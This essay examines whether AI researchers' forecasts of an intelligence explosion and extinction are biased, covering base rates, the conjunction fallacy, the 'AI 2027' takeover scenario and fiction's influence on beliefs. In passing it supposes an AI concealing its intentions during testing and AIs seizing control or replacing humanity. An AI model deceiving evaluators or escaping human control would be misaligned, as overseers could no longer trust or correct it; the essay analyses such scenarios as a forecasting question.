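### Closer to the evidence, or paid to believe?

Company researchers see models before anyone else does. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and the objections that then proved false. Outsiders should give company researchers' opinion extra weight if this experience convinced them, but not if they were convinced before they arrived, or by their pay and colleagues.

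The most direct test would be to interview the same researchers before they join a company, after a year there, and again after they leave and have sold their shares. Suppose university researchers give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance on average, and company researchers 60%. If new recruits already say 45%, then 25 of the 40 points of difference come from selection. If they rise to 60% on the job and fall back to 55% after leaving, about 5 points disappear along with the salary and the colleagues who expect an explosion. The remaining 10 points might reflect what they saw inside, habit, or the influence of friends who still work there, and people who leave may differ from those who stay. Four former company researchers took part in the 2025 interviews and held mixed views about how clear the path was. Four people are too few to settle anything, but former company researchers are the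 most useful group to interview in larger numbers.

A second test would give outsiders the same evidence. A company could let a group of sceptical professors use its unreleased models for several months and publish whatever they conclude. If they moved towards the company view, that would suggest that access explains the gap. This test is becoming more necessary and perhaps less likely to happen. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

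Comparing private with public statements would help to identify salesmanship, because company researchers who exaggerate for investors should sound more confident on stage than in anonymous interviews. The participants in 2025 were anonymous, and those at the companies still treated the subject as serious, which counts against deliberate exaggeration by these particular researchers. It doesn't rule out selection, because sincere believers give the same answer in public and in private. Anonymous answers are therefore not enough. Both groups would also have to write down dated predictions that both can check, such as how long a task the next public models will complete. People whose beliefs follow their pay should repeatedly err in the direction that suits their employer, while people with better evidence should make smaller errors.

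## Is sounding like science fiction a reason to doubt a prediction?

Professional pressure may explain why some researchers scoff at speculative accounts of AI, but they could still be right. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a column from autumn 2026, refers to the extinction that some AI researchers warn of as a "Black Mirror future", after a television series about technology going wrong. The phrase could mean that the prediction resembles a story, or that such large changes rarely happen. Resemblance to a story is usually weak evidence against a prediction. The rarity of large changes is better evidence, but its strength depends on which past cases people count.

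### The case for doubt

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that the reaction "that's too wild" usually rests on a comparison with similar cases. His example is a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google. A listener may find no flaw in her plan and still not believe her, because there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none become anything like Google. This comparison gives the listener a prior, the probability they start with before looking at the evidence for the particular claim.

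Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls this kind of reasoning about AI "default scepticism". The view he discusses combines three predictions: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. The predicted transformation would be the largest and fastest in history, so Williams thinks the prediction needs extraordinary evidence.

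Many earlier predictions of great change have failed. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls that in 1014, with Vikings overrunning England, the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end. But failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence against new ones than they seem, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Any surviving society will have seen only failures, whether the danger was large or small. Failed predictions of lesser disasters, or of marvels, don't have this problem.

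People also have limited time to investigate strange claims. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. Writing about nanotechnology, he objected to arguments that go from what might become possible to a duty to act now. For example, if medicine could conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates drop the "if" and say that anyone who questions the research is complicit in murder.

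Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so it is important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann objected that this unfairly shifts the burden of proof, because it treats being unable to rule something out as a sufficient reason to take it seriously. He pointed out that with global warming, people first checked that the trend was real. Bostrom was right that a confident "no" needs support too, but his remark gives no reason to think human-level AI is likely.

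Another reason to doubt a claim is that no observation could refute it. Under the averaging rule that Carlsmith uses, someone who gives a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and who would move to 20% if it misbehaved in a test, must move below 10% if it behaves well. If they would move to 20% either way, because they would take good behavior as a sign that the system is hiding its intentions, they will learn nothing from the test and should have said 20% before it began.

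Many predictions about AI can be shown to be false, however. A prediction of human extinction by 2036 is false if people are alive in 2037, and researchers can test predictions about the automation of research by measuring how much of their own work AI has taken over. An undated warning is much harder to test, so readers have good reason to ask its author what evidence would count against it.

### How much does the resemblance add?

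Bayes' rule shows how far the resemblance to fiction should move someone from their prior. Nobody has measured how often true and false predictions sound like fiction, so the figures here are only illustrative. Take 10,000 predictions of great change, of which 1% are true. Suppose that 60% of the true ones sound like science fiction, and 90% of the false ones do. Then 60 true predictions and 8,910 false ones sound like fiction. The chance that one of these is true is:

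(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 60 / 8,970 ≈ 0.67%

Hearing that a prediction sounds like fiction therefore lowers its probability from 1% to 0.67%. If true and false predictions sounded like fiction equally often, the probability would stay at 1%.

The prior matters far more than the resemblance to fiction. With the same frequencies, someone who starts at 20% ends at about 14%. The resemblance could cut a probability from 1% to 0.1% only if no more than about 9% of true predictions sounded like fiction. That is hard to believe for predictions of great change, since transatlantic voice radio and the atomic bomb both sounded like fiction beforehand.

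A busy person might still use resemblance to science fiction as a quick filter. In this example, rejecting everything that sounds like fiction would remove 90% of the false predictions, but also 60% of the true ones. That may be acceptable for someone deciding what to read, but it is a poor rule for a government that wants warning of rare and very large changes, because it would discard most of the predictions it was looking for.

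Forecasters can also easily count the resemblance twice. If someone got their 1% from a list of failed predictions that all sounded like fiction, they shouldn't lower it again, because the figure already reflects how such predictions turn out. Writers can also change how a prediction sounds. In the example, a prediction of great change that doesn't sound like fiction has a 3.9% chance of being true, nearly six times as high as one that does. An author who wrote about productivity instead of robots would seem to gain that advantage, but the event would be no more likely.

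### Which past cases should count?

If a forecast depends mostly on the prior, forecasters need a way to estimate that prior. The usual method is to choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how often the event happened in them. Different reference classes can give very different estimates.

Karnofsky gives the example of his own claim that this century has a 15–30% chance of being the most important in human history. Counting all the centuries of human existence so far, and assuming a future about as long, gives a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million. But if people will probably begin to settle the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, this century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. The prior can therefore change by a factor of 10,000 before anyone considers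 evidence about AI. Even the most favourable prior is more than a hundred times lower than Karnofsky's estimate, and he accepts that other evidence has to make up the difference.

Another approach uses only how long people have been trying. If an attempt has failed in each of N years, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success within the next m years at m/(N + m + 1). In 2021 people had been trying to build AGI for about 65 years, so the rule gives a 15/81 chance of success by 2036, or 19%. If they had been trying for 2,000 years, it would give 0.7%. Sixty-five years of failure is therefore weak evidence that AGI won't be built soon.

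Laplace's rule tends to give high estimates, since it starts by giving the first year's attempt an even chance. Open Philanthropy commissioned a more careful analysis along these lines, which Karnofsky summarises. Its best guesses in 2021 were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%. By design, the figures leave out everything else people know about AI. The best guesses are far from certainty, but far above the 1% that someone might get from a list of failed prophecies.

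| Past cases | What they suggest | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of radical technological change | Very few come true on time | Some come true late, and nobody has a full list |
| Electricity, the internet and similar technologies | Great change, spread over decades | None of them could do research |
| Years spent trying to build AGI | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | The method ignores how AI is progressing |
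| Growth of the world economy over millennia | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 | Growth has been fairly steady for 200 years |
| Arrivals of more capable species | Less capable species often lose out | People design AI and can decide how to use it |

The sharpest contrast is between failed technology predictions and arrivals of more capable species. Neanderthals and many of the largest animals of Australia and the Americas disappeared after modern humans arrived, although scientists dispute how large a part humans played. Suppose 1 in 100 predictions of radical technology comes true on time, and 8 in 10 arrivals of a more capable species end badly for the species already there. Someone who judged the danger only from the technology predictions would feel much safer than someone who judged it only from the arrivals of species.

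These two rates partly concern different questions. Failed predictions are evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by a given date, and past arrivals of species are evidence about what would happen if it did. Someone who accepted both figures would put the chance of disaster by that date at 0.8%. If evidence about AI then raised the chance of arrival to 50%, the chance of disaster would rise to 40%, because the chance of disaster given arrival would still be 80%.

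But much of the dispute is about whether AI belongs with species at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They reject treating it as "akin to a separate species" and argue that it is a tool people can keep under control. Someone who accepts this will draw a base rate from past technologies, while someone who expects AI to pursue its own goals will draw one from species. The choice of base rate reflects what the forecaster already believed about AI, so neither base rate can settle which view is right.

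### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion about extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that forecasters have no sound way to estimate its probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers. Even Greece's possible exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, resembled other failed negotiations and broken agreements. But we can learn almost nothing from past extinctions of animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

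Forecasters who lack past cases can sometimes use a theory instead. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen, while physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

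Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whom to trust either. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. If both answered questions whose probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that the other forecaster was better would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

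Those numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only 1% of the questions. A test of only rare events would reveal the exaggeration much sooner. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there should be about a 95% chance that at least one happens. If none does, they have probably been exaggerating. Even so, someone who predicts rare earthquakes and bank failures well might not do as well on AI.

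Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these figures, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about something without precedent. When a reader of their essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, they answered that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify the estimates they rely on. This principle is about what governments may do, so someone can accept it without thinking that extinction is unlikely.

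Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe but says experts' guesses may be the best evidence available. He recommends that analysts also use methods for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes that people can separate "speculative risk" from other risk and give it a lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case against precise numbers, but an unreliable estimate of 5% may be too low as well as too high.

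### Unlikely futures and strange ones

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should ask which work would protect or produce the most value. She warned that avoiding scenarios that seemed too speculative would leave scientific progress without guidance and mean giving up some of the most important projects in ethics. Cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough. For example, a 1% chance that 100 million people will die has the same expected death toll as the certain death of one million.

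This reply needs a limit, because anyone can invent a terrible outcome. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, then a new particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Better safe than sorry*, demanded that physicists turn it on at once, joking that nobody could exclude the possibility that aliens would visit next year and find people laughable for not having produced a Higgs boson. If "we cannot exclude it" were enough to justify a decision, it would support both running the machine and shutting it down. Roache's approach therefore requires at least a rough judgment of which remote possibilities are more likely than others, and Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasters cannot make that judgment for extinction.

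Other philosophers have sought a middle position. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, allows far-fetched examples in basic moral philosophy if their use can be justified, but thinks they can do harm in applied ethics by distracting from urgent problems. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology as a kind of exploratory philosophy, as long as people are clear about how little they know. Nordmann himself did not object to science fiction as a thought experiment about what people want from technology.

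Nordmann also suggested recognising reasonable extrapolations by checking whether the vision behind them guides research that already has funding. In 2007 he could treat human-level AI as incredible, but it now deserves attention by his test, since the leading companies fund research aimed at it and already use AI to do part of that research.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues that rejecting predictions that sound like science fiction does not leave a sceptic with an ordinary future. He believes that people could develop the technology this century to spread throughout the galaxy. On a "conservative" view, this takes 100,000 years, but the two dates are almost indistinguishable on a timeline of the galaxy's billions of years, so someone who holds that view must also believe that people now live at an extraordinary moment. A "skeptical" view, that nobody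 from Earth will ever spread throughout the galaxy, requires great confidence that the technology is impossible, that all future generations will choose not to do it, or that humanity will go extinct first.

If every view is strange, we can't use strangeness to judge which one is true. But this argument is about the very long run, so it gives little support to predictions about the next ten years. A person can accept that humanity's distant future will be astonishing and still expect 2036 to look much like 2026. Karnofsky admits that the conservative view lacks the urgency of his own, and urgency is what matters to someone deciding whether to prepare now.

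### Direction, speed and scale

Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. This happened thirty years after that deadline. Whether to list it as a failed prediction depends on the list's purpose. An investor who needed the machine by 1967 would have lost money, but someone who concluded that computers would never play chess well would have made a worse mistake.

Williams makes the same distinction about superintelligence. He sympathises with the sceptics and thinks AI may improve itself more slowly, and have more uneven abilities and more gradual effects, than the believers expect. But he argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about the speed and scale of AI's development, not about where it is heading. He also admits that none of those arguments is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that the believers may be right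 about speed as well.

The evidence he cites from 2026 is much stronger on the direction of AI progress than on its speed. AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with Claude in November. The evaluation group METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI itself was probably causing most of the current acceleration.

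After these results, it is no longer plausible that language models only rearrange text they have seen, or that deep learning stopped improving years ago. It is also hard to maintain that predictions of superintelligence have no basis at all. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". Her reason is that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström replies that this argument would rule out predicting any invention, because anyone who could describe a future invention in such detail would already know how to make it.

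Hattiangadi's argument about the date is stronger. By Bayes' rule, the results of 2026 support the predicted direction more than the predicted timetable. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be astonishing if AI could only imitate, but it is quite likely whether AI transforms the world within five years or takes forty. Suppose the year's results were twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. Someone who had given the fast world a 10% chance and the slow world 90% should now give the fast world about 18%.

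People can therefore still reasonably doubt that AI will spread quickly through the economy, or that its success in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, will carry over to work that is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities also still holds, because a mathematical proof gives little evidence about whether people will lose control of the system that found it.

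People with these doubts can still expect very large changes. Williams, a sceptic, said in his interview with Mounk that he expected a technological revolution at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time. That prediction would have sounded like science fiction to most AI researchers ten years earlier.

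## Do stories and vivid scenarios mislead forecasters?

A detailed story about the future can make an event seem more likely than it is, and psychologists have found this effect in professional forecasters as well as students. Novels and films can also teach false facts that people later mistake for things they already knew. These findings support the worry that stories mislead people who take speculative futures seriously. But stories can also mislead doubters, who may find one story unbelievable and conclude that its outcome couldn't happen any other way.

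### Why added detail makes a story convincing

The chance that two things are both true can't be higher than the chance that the first is true. People break this rule when they judge a story more probable with an added detail than without it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students in British Columbia a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second statement. The students apparently judged how well each statement fitted Linda's description, which suggests a feminist more than a bank teller.

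People also judge a forecast more likely when an added detail supplies a cause. In April 1982, some students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, even though a flood could have many other causes.

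Three months later, Tversky and Kahneman tried similar questions on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%, while another put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. He suggests that readers count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

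Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, but the forecasters still thought the outcome very unlikely. An effect that size could turn a 1% estimate of an AI catastrophe into 3%, but it could hardly explain an estimate of 50%. However, the experiment tested a single sentence, and nobody knows how much a long scenario, or years spent among people who discuss such scenarios, would raise an estimate.

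A detail is most persuasive when it seems to explain the rest of the story. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the same error. Giving every event a plausible cause therefore makes a scenario more convincing, even though each cause is one more thing that has to happen.

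### How unlikely is a long story?

Suppose a story has eight steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story happening is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, but a reader may expect the ending because every step seems likely.

The outcome can still be fairly likely, because there may be other ways to reach it. If three independent routes of this kind lead to it, the chance that all three fail is about 0.83³, or 58%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%. Adding detail to a story makes the story less likely without making its outcome less likely. These figures depend heavily on the chance of each step.

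| Chance of each step | Chance of one eight-step story | Chance that at least one of three independent stories comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 26 billion | About 1 in 9 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 17% | 42% |
| 95% | 66% | 96% |

Stories about AI are rarely independent of each other, because in nearly all of them somebody must first build a highly capable system. If the three routes with 80% steps shared their first four steps, the chance of the outcome would fall from 42% to 33%. A list of ten ways that AI could cause a disaster therefore gives fewer than ten separate reasons to expect one.

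Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also produce estimates that are far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, which came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but using 50% for every stage ignores the evidence from earlier successes. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should be higher.

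### The argument over "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of its two endings, replaces humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argues that it persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. He quotes passages that read like a thriller, including one about a president who worries that the AIs may betray him. He compares readers' reactions to the mistake people make in the Linda problem, where they judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. He approves of the attempt to shake people out of passivity, but he calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science."

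Marcus complains that the authors describe no alternative scenarios and don't say how likely any scenario is. This is too strong, because they wrote two endings and published separate forecasts of some important steps. But someone who reads only the story sees each event follow smoothly from the last, with no probabilities to show where things might have gone differently.

Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight unlikely events, each with an independent 5% chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He calls 5% generous but doesn't derive it from evidence, and it would be far too low today for at least one of these events, AI agents that help to advance AI research. He assumes independence for simplicity, but this makes a very large difference to the result. If two events each have a 5% chance, the chance of both is 0.25% when they are independent, but 3% if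 the first would raise the chance of the second to 60%, as reliable AI agents might do for automated research.

The calculation also gives only the chance that everything happens as written, including an ending in which the AI keeps bioengineered humanlike creatures that approve of all its work. The scenario could be wrong about those creatures and right that people will lose control of AI. Marcus himself says that if one step arrives late, everything after it moves back. The delay would make the dates wrong but wouldn't prevent the outcome.

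AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, defends its level of detail on the scenario's website. The group says that describing the whole picture helped them notice questions and connections they had missed, much as militaries learn from simulating a war over Taiwan. They also say that concrete predictions, and concrete disagreements from critics, will let people judge years later who was right.

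This is a good defence of writing the scenario, but it doesn't answer the worry about reading it. A vivid story can raise readers' estimates immediately, but they can't see its errors until the dates pass. Learning in 2028 which details were wrong doesn't help a politician who acted on the story in 2025. The claim that writing a scenario improves the writer's judgment is easier to test, because psychologists have run experiments on people who imagine futures and then forecast them.

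### Does imagining a future improve forecasts of it?

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students were more likely to predict a candidate's victory if they had imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that an event seems more likely to people after they explain it because they have worked out causes for it. Carroll proposed that it may seem more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine. Other psychologists found a similar effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime.

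Carroll's students learned nothing new about either candidate, so the exercise gave them no reason to change their forecasts. It also took little effort. A person who spends months writing about an AI takeover will probably find takeover easier to imagine, and may mistake that ease for evidence. The same is true of someone who spends months imagining an AI boom that ends in disappointment.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the effect in political experts, collecting their forecasts for almost 20 years. The experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. Those he called foxes, who combined many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of knowledge, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything.

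Tetlock once asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then had them judge many specific paths, with different elections, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 100%. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' answers did so for the simple question, but averaged 158% after they considered the separate paths. The total was 209% for "foxes", Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory.

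Forecasters can divide their probabilities by the total so that they add up to 100%, but this doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives break-up a 10% chance and survival 90%. After the expert imagines a dozen ways for Canada to break up, the estimates for those paths add up to 68%, while survival stays at 90%. Dividing by the total of 158% gives break-up a 43% chance, more than four times the original estimate, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. The foxes in Tetlock's exercise also didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

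In *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan adds that foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, presumably because they knew enough to make each path convincing. Hedgehogs were less affected because they scoffed at odd possibilities, which is evidence that dismissing them can sometimes protect a forecaster. Caplan takes the exercise as a warning that minds can be too open.

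However, Canada did not break up, so any exercise that raised experts' estimates of a break-up was bound to make them less accurate and make dismissing such scenarios look wise. Caplan mentions only one other topic, the Japanese economy, and says the exercise also raised experts' probabilities for events there that didn't happen. If Tetlock had asked in 1985 about the break-up of the Soviet Union, imagining how it could happen might have improved the forecasts. Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are a mistake whatever happens, but the exercise can't show how often dismissing speculative scenarios makes forecasts more accurate.

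A larger experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. The volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and most had some postgraduate education. They forecast world events from September 2011 to April 2012, and the researchers scored them by squared error, from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

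People with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, although probability training worked better. Among volunteers who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower scores are better). In the middle weeks, these volunteers scored 0.40 with or without scenario training and 0.36 with probability training.

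The scenario lesson taught people to think of more possible futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the errors Tetlock's experts made. Mellers and colleagues didn't test the warnings separately, so it's unclear whether the imagining or the warnings improved the forecasts. Their questions also stayed open for only about three months on average. The result shows that people can be taught to use scenarios without becoming worse forecasters, at least in the short run, but it doesn't show that scenarios improve forecasts of events decades away.

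### What readers learn from fiction

People pick up facts from novels, even though they can usually tell a novel from a news report. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false statements about the real world. In a general knowledge test soon afterwards, participants used both kinds of statement in their answers, and reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a statement also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a false answer that people rarely gave without having read it.

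Warning readers that a story contains errors doesn't help much. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students this warning, and the students relied on the stories just as heavily as without it. Easier stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference. Asking readers to look for an error after every sentence did reduce the effect, but Dreyer (2013), summarizing this research, notes that readers still repeated 5% of the errors they had spotted.

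Knowing the right answer gave little protection either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people took a knowledge test and then read stories containing false statements. The statements later misled them as often on facts they had known as on facts they hadn't. People were misled even on answers they had originally given with the greatest confidence.

These experiments tested isolated facts, not beliefs about how the world works or what will happen. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) concludes that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory, although fiction can still influence their beliefs. Viewers of *The Terminator* know that Skynet isn't real, but they could more easily absorb an assumption behind the plot, such as that a machine becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. Nobody seems to have tested whether films about AI influence forecasts in this way.

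### Does expertise protect people?

Tversky and Kahneman also gave their test to 103 hospital doctors, using medical cases. One patient had a blood clot in the lung after a gallbladder operation. Shortness of breath is typical of such a clot and partial paralysis is very unusual, but most doctors ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five cases, an average of 91% made this error when they saw both options. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their own mistakes, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

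Training in statistics seems to have helped only when the comparison between the two statements about Linda was obvious. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements, 36% made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates given the same task. But when the statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them wrongly. Someone reading a scenario usually sees no shorter version to compare it with.

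Some psychologists think the experiments exaggerate the problem, because "probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday speech. People make the error much less often when they estimate how many people in a group fit each description. Misunderstanding the question may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. When 60 students had to choose which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the longer one, even though it could win only if the shorter one did too.

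Researchers have found that details mislead doctors and professional forecasters, and that branching scenarios mislead political experts. The evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and that people learn false facts from stories, comes mainly from experiments on students. None of the experiments tested AI researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' median probability estimate was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction caused by AI in any way. The conjunction fallacy would produce this pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

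### What fiction gets wrong about AI

Writers choose what happens in a story to hold an audience, so how often an event appears in fiction is weak evidence of how likely it is. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2007 essay about what he called fictional evidence. He observed that people who mention *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI treat it like a historical case that any other view has to explain, even though they rarely think it is a prophecy. A novelist also has to pick one thing to happen next and can't divide the probability among several, as a forecaster can.

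Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found four hopes about intelligent machines, each paired with a fear, in about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. People hope to live far longer but fear losing their humanity, hope for freedom from work but fear becoming useless, hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear losing interest in each other, and hope for power over enemies but fear that the machines will rebel. These outcomes are all extreme. A modest one, such as a machine that raises productivity by 2% a year, would be hard to make into an engaging film.

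Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction, argues that fictional AI is mainly a way to tell dramas about people. A robot that wants freedom can stand for a slave or a worker, and the story doesn't depend on whether anyone could build such a robot. She objects to treating such stories as technology assessment. In her view, they distract from risks such as surveillance and discrimination by governments and companies that use AI.

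Drama encourages writers to give AI humanlike motives, such as resentment, pride or a longing for freedom, because the audience has to understand why a villain acts. Researchers who fear loss of control generally don't assume any of these motives. Russell's warning, for example, is about a machine that does exactly what people told it to do.

Film-makers also need something to show, and a robot is easier to film than software. But an AI system doesn't need a body to find security flaws in other software, write persuasive messages or move money. Robots would matter more in a story where AI takes over physical work, such as building and repairing its own data centres. The clumsiness of today's robots is a reasonable objection to that story, but not to one about cyberattacks.

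Many stories have a single machine as the villain, so the hero can win by destroying it. In reality, companies run many copies of the same model, and several companies have models of similar ability. This could make things safer, if some systems help people control others, or more dangerous, if nobody can shut down all the copies. A film with one central computer gives its audience no reason to think about either possibility.

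Stories about AI often begin when a machine suddenly becomes conscious and turns against its makers. Researchers can measure progress in AI capabilities without knowing whether the systems are conscious. Existing arguments about an intelligence explosion depend on how well AI does research, and even the fastest explosion in these arguments is a process of growth rather than a sudden awakening.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that humanlike depictions of AI were common there too. One paper defined an intelligent machine as a sentient one. Another predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality, and another divided the future into the periods before and after AI becomes conscious.

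The review leaves out most reports, books and online essays, where much of the technical argument about AI risk first appeared. Bareis and colleagues also used "rogue AI" as a search term, which may have favoured dramatic papers. They show that careless assumptions have entered academic journals, but not how common those assumptions are among the people who build AI or work on its safety.

The papers also can't show that fiction put those assumptions there. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) suggests that people may keep discussing AGI partly because of characters such as HAL 9000 and Data from *Star Trek*. But it also describes ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's own words into questions. Users thought it had empathy and a personality. People can therefore get the idea that a machine has feelings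 from chatting with it, even if films haven't suggested it to them.

### What AI researchers read

The best direct evidence about fiction's influence on AI researchers is a small interview study by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, *What AI researchers read*. They asked twenty researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and its place in their work. The researchers said their reading had affected what they studied, their choice of career, their professional community, how they explained their work, and how they thought about ethics and pictured future societies.

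The effects on research were mostly indirect. A researcher in network technology said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't supplied their ideas. Another, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one participant want to become a real version of Susan Calvin, the robot expert in them.

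Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, warns that famous cases of fiction leading directly to an invention are rare and often untrue. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, although people often credit his fiction. One of his stories did inspire Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying unsuccessfully to design a lift into space.

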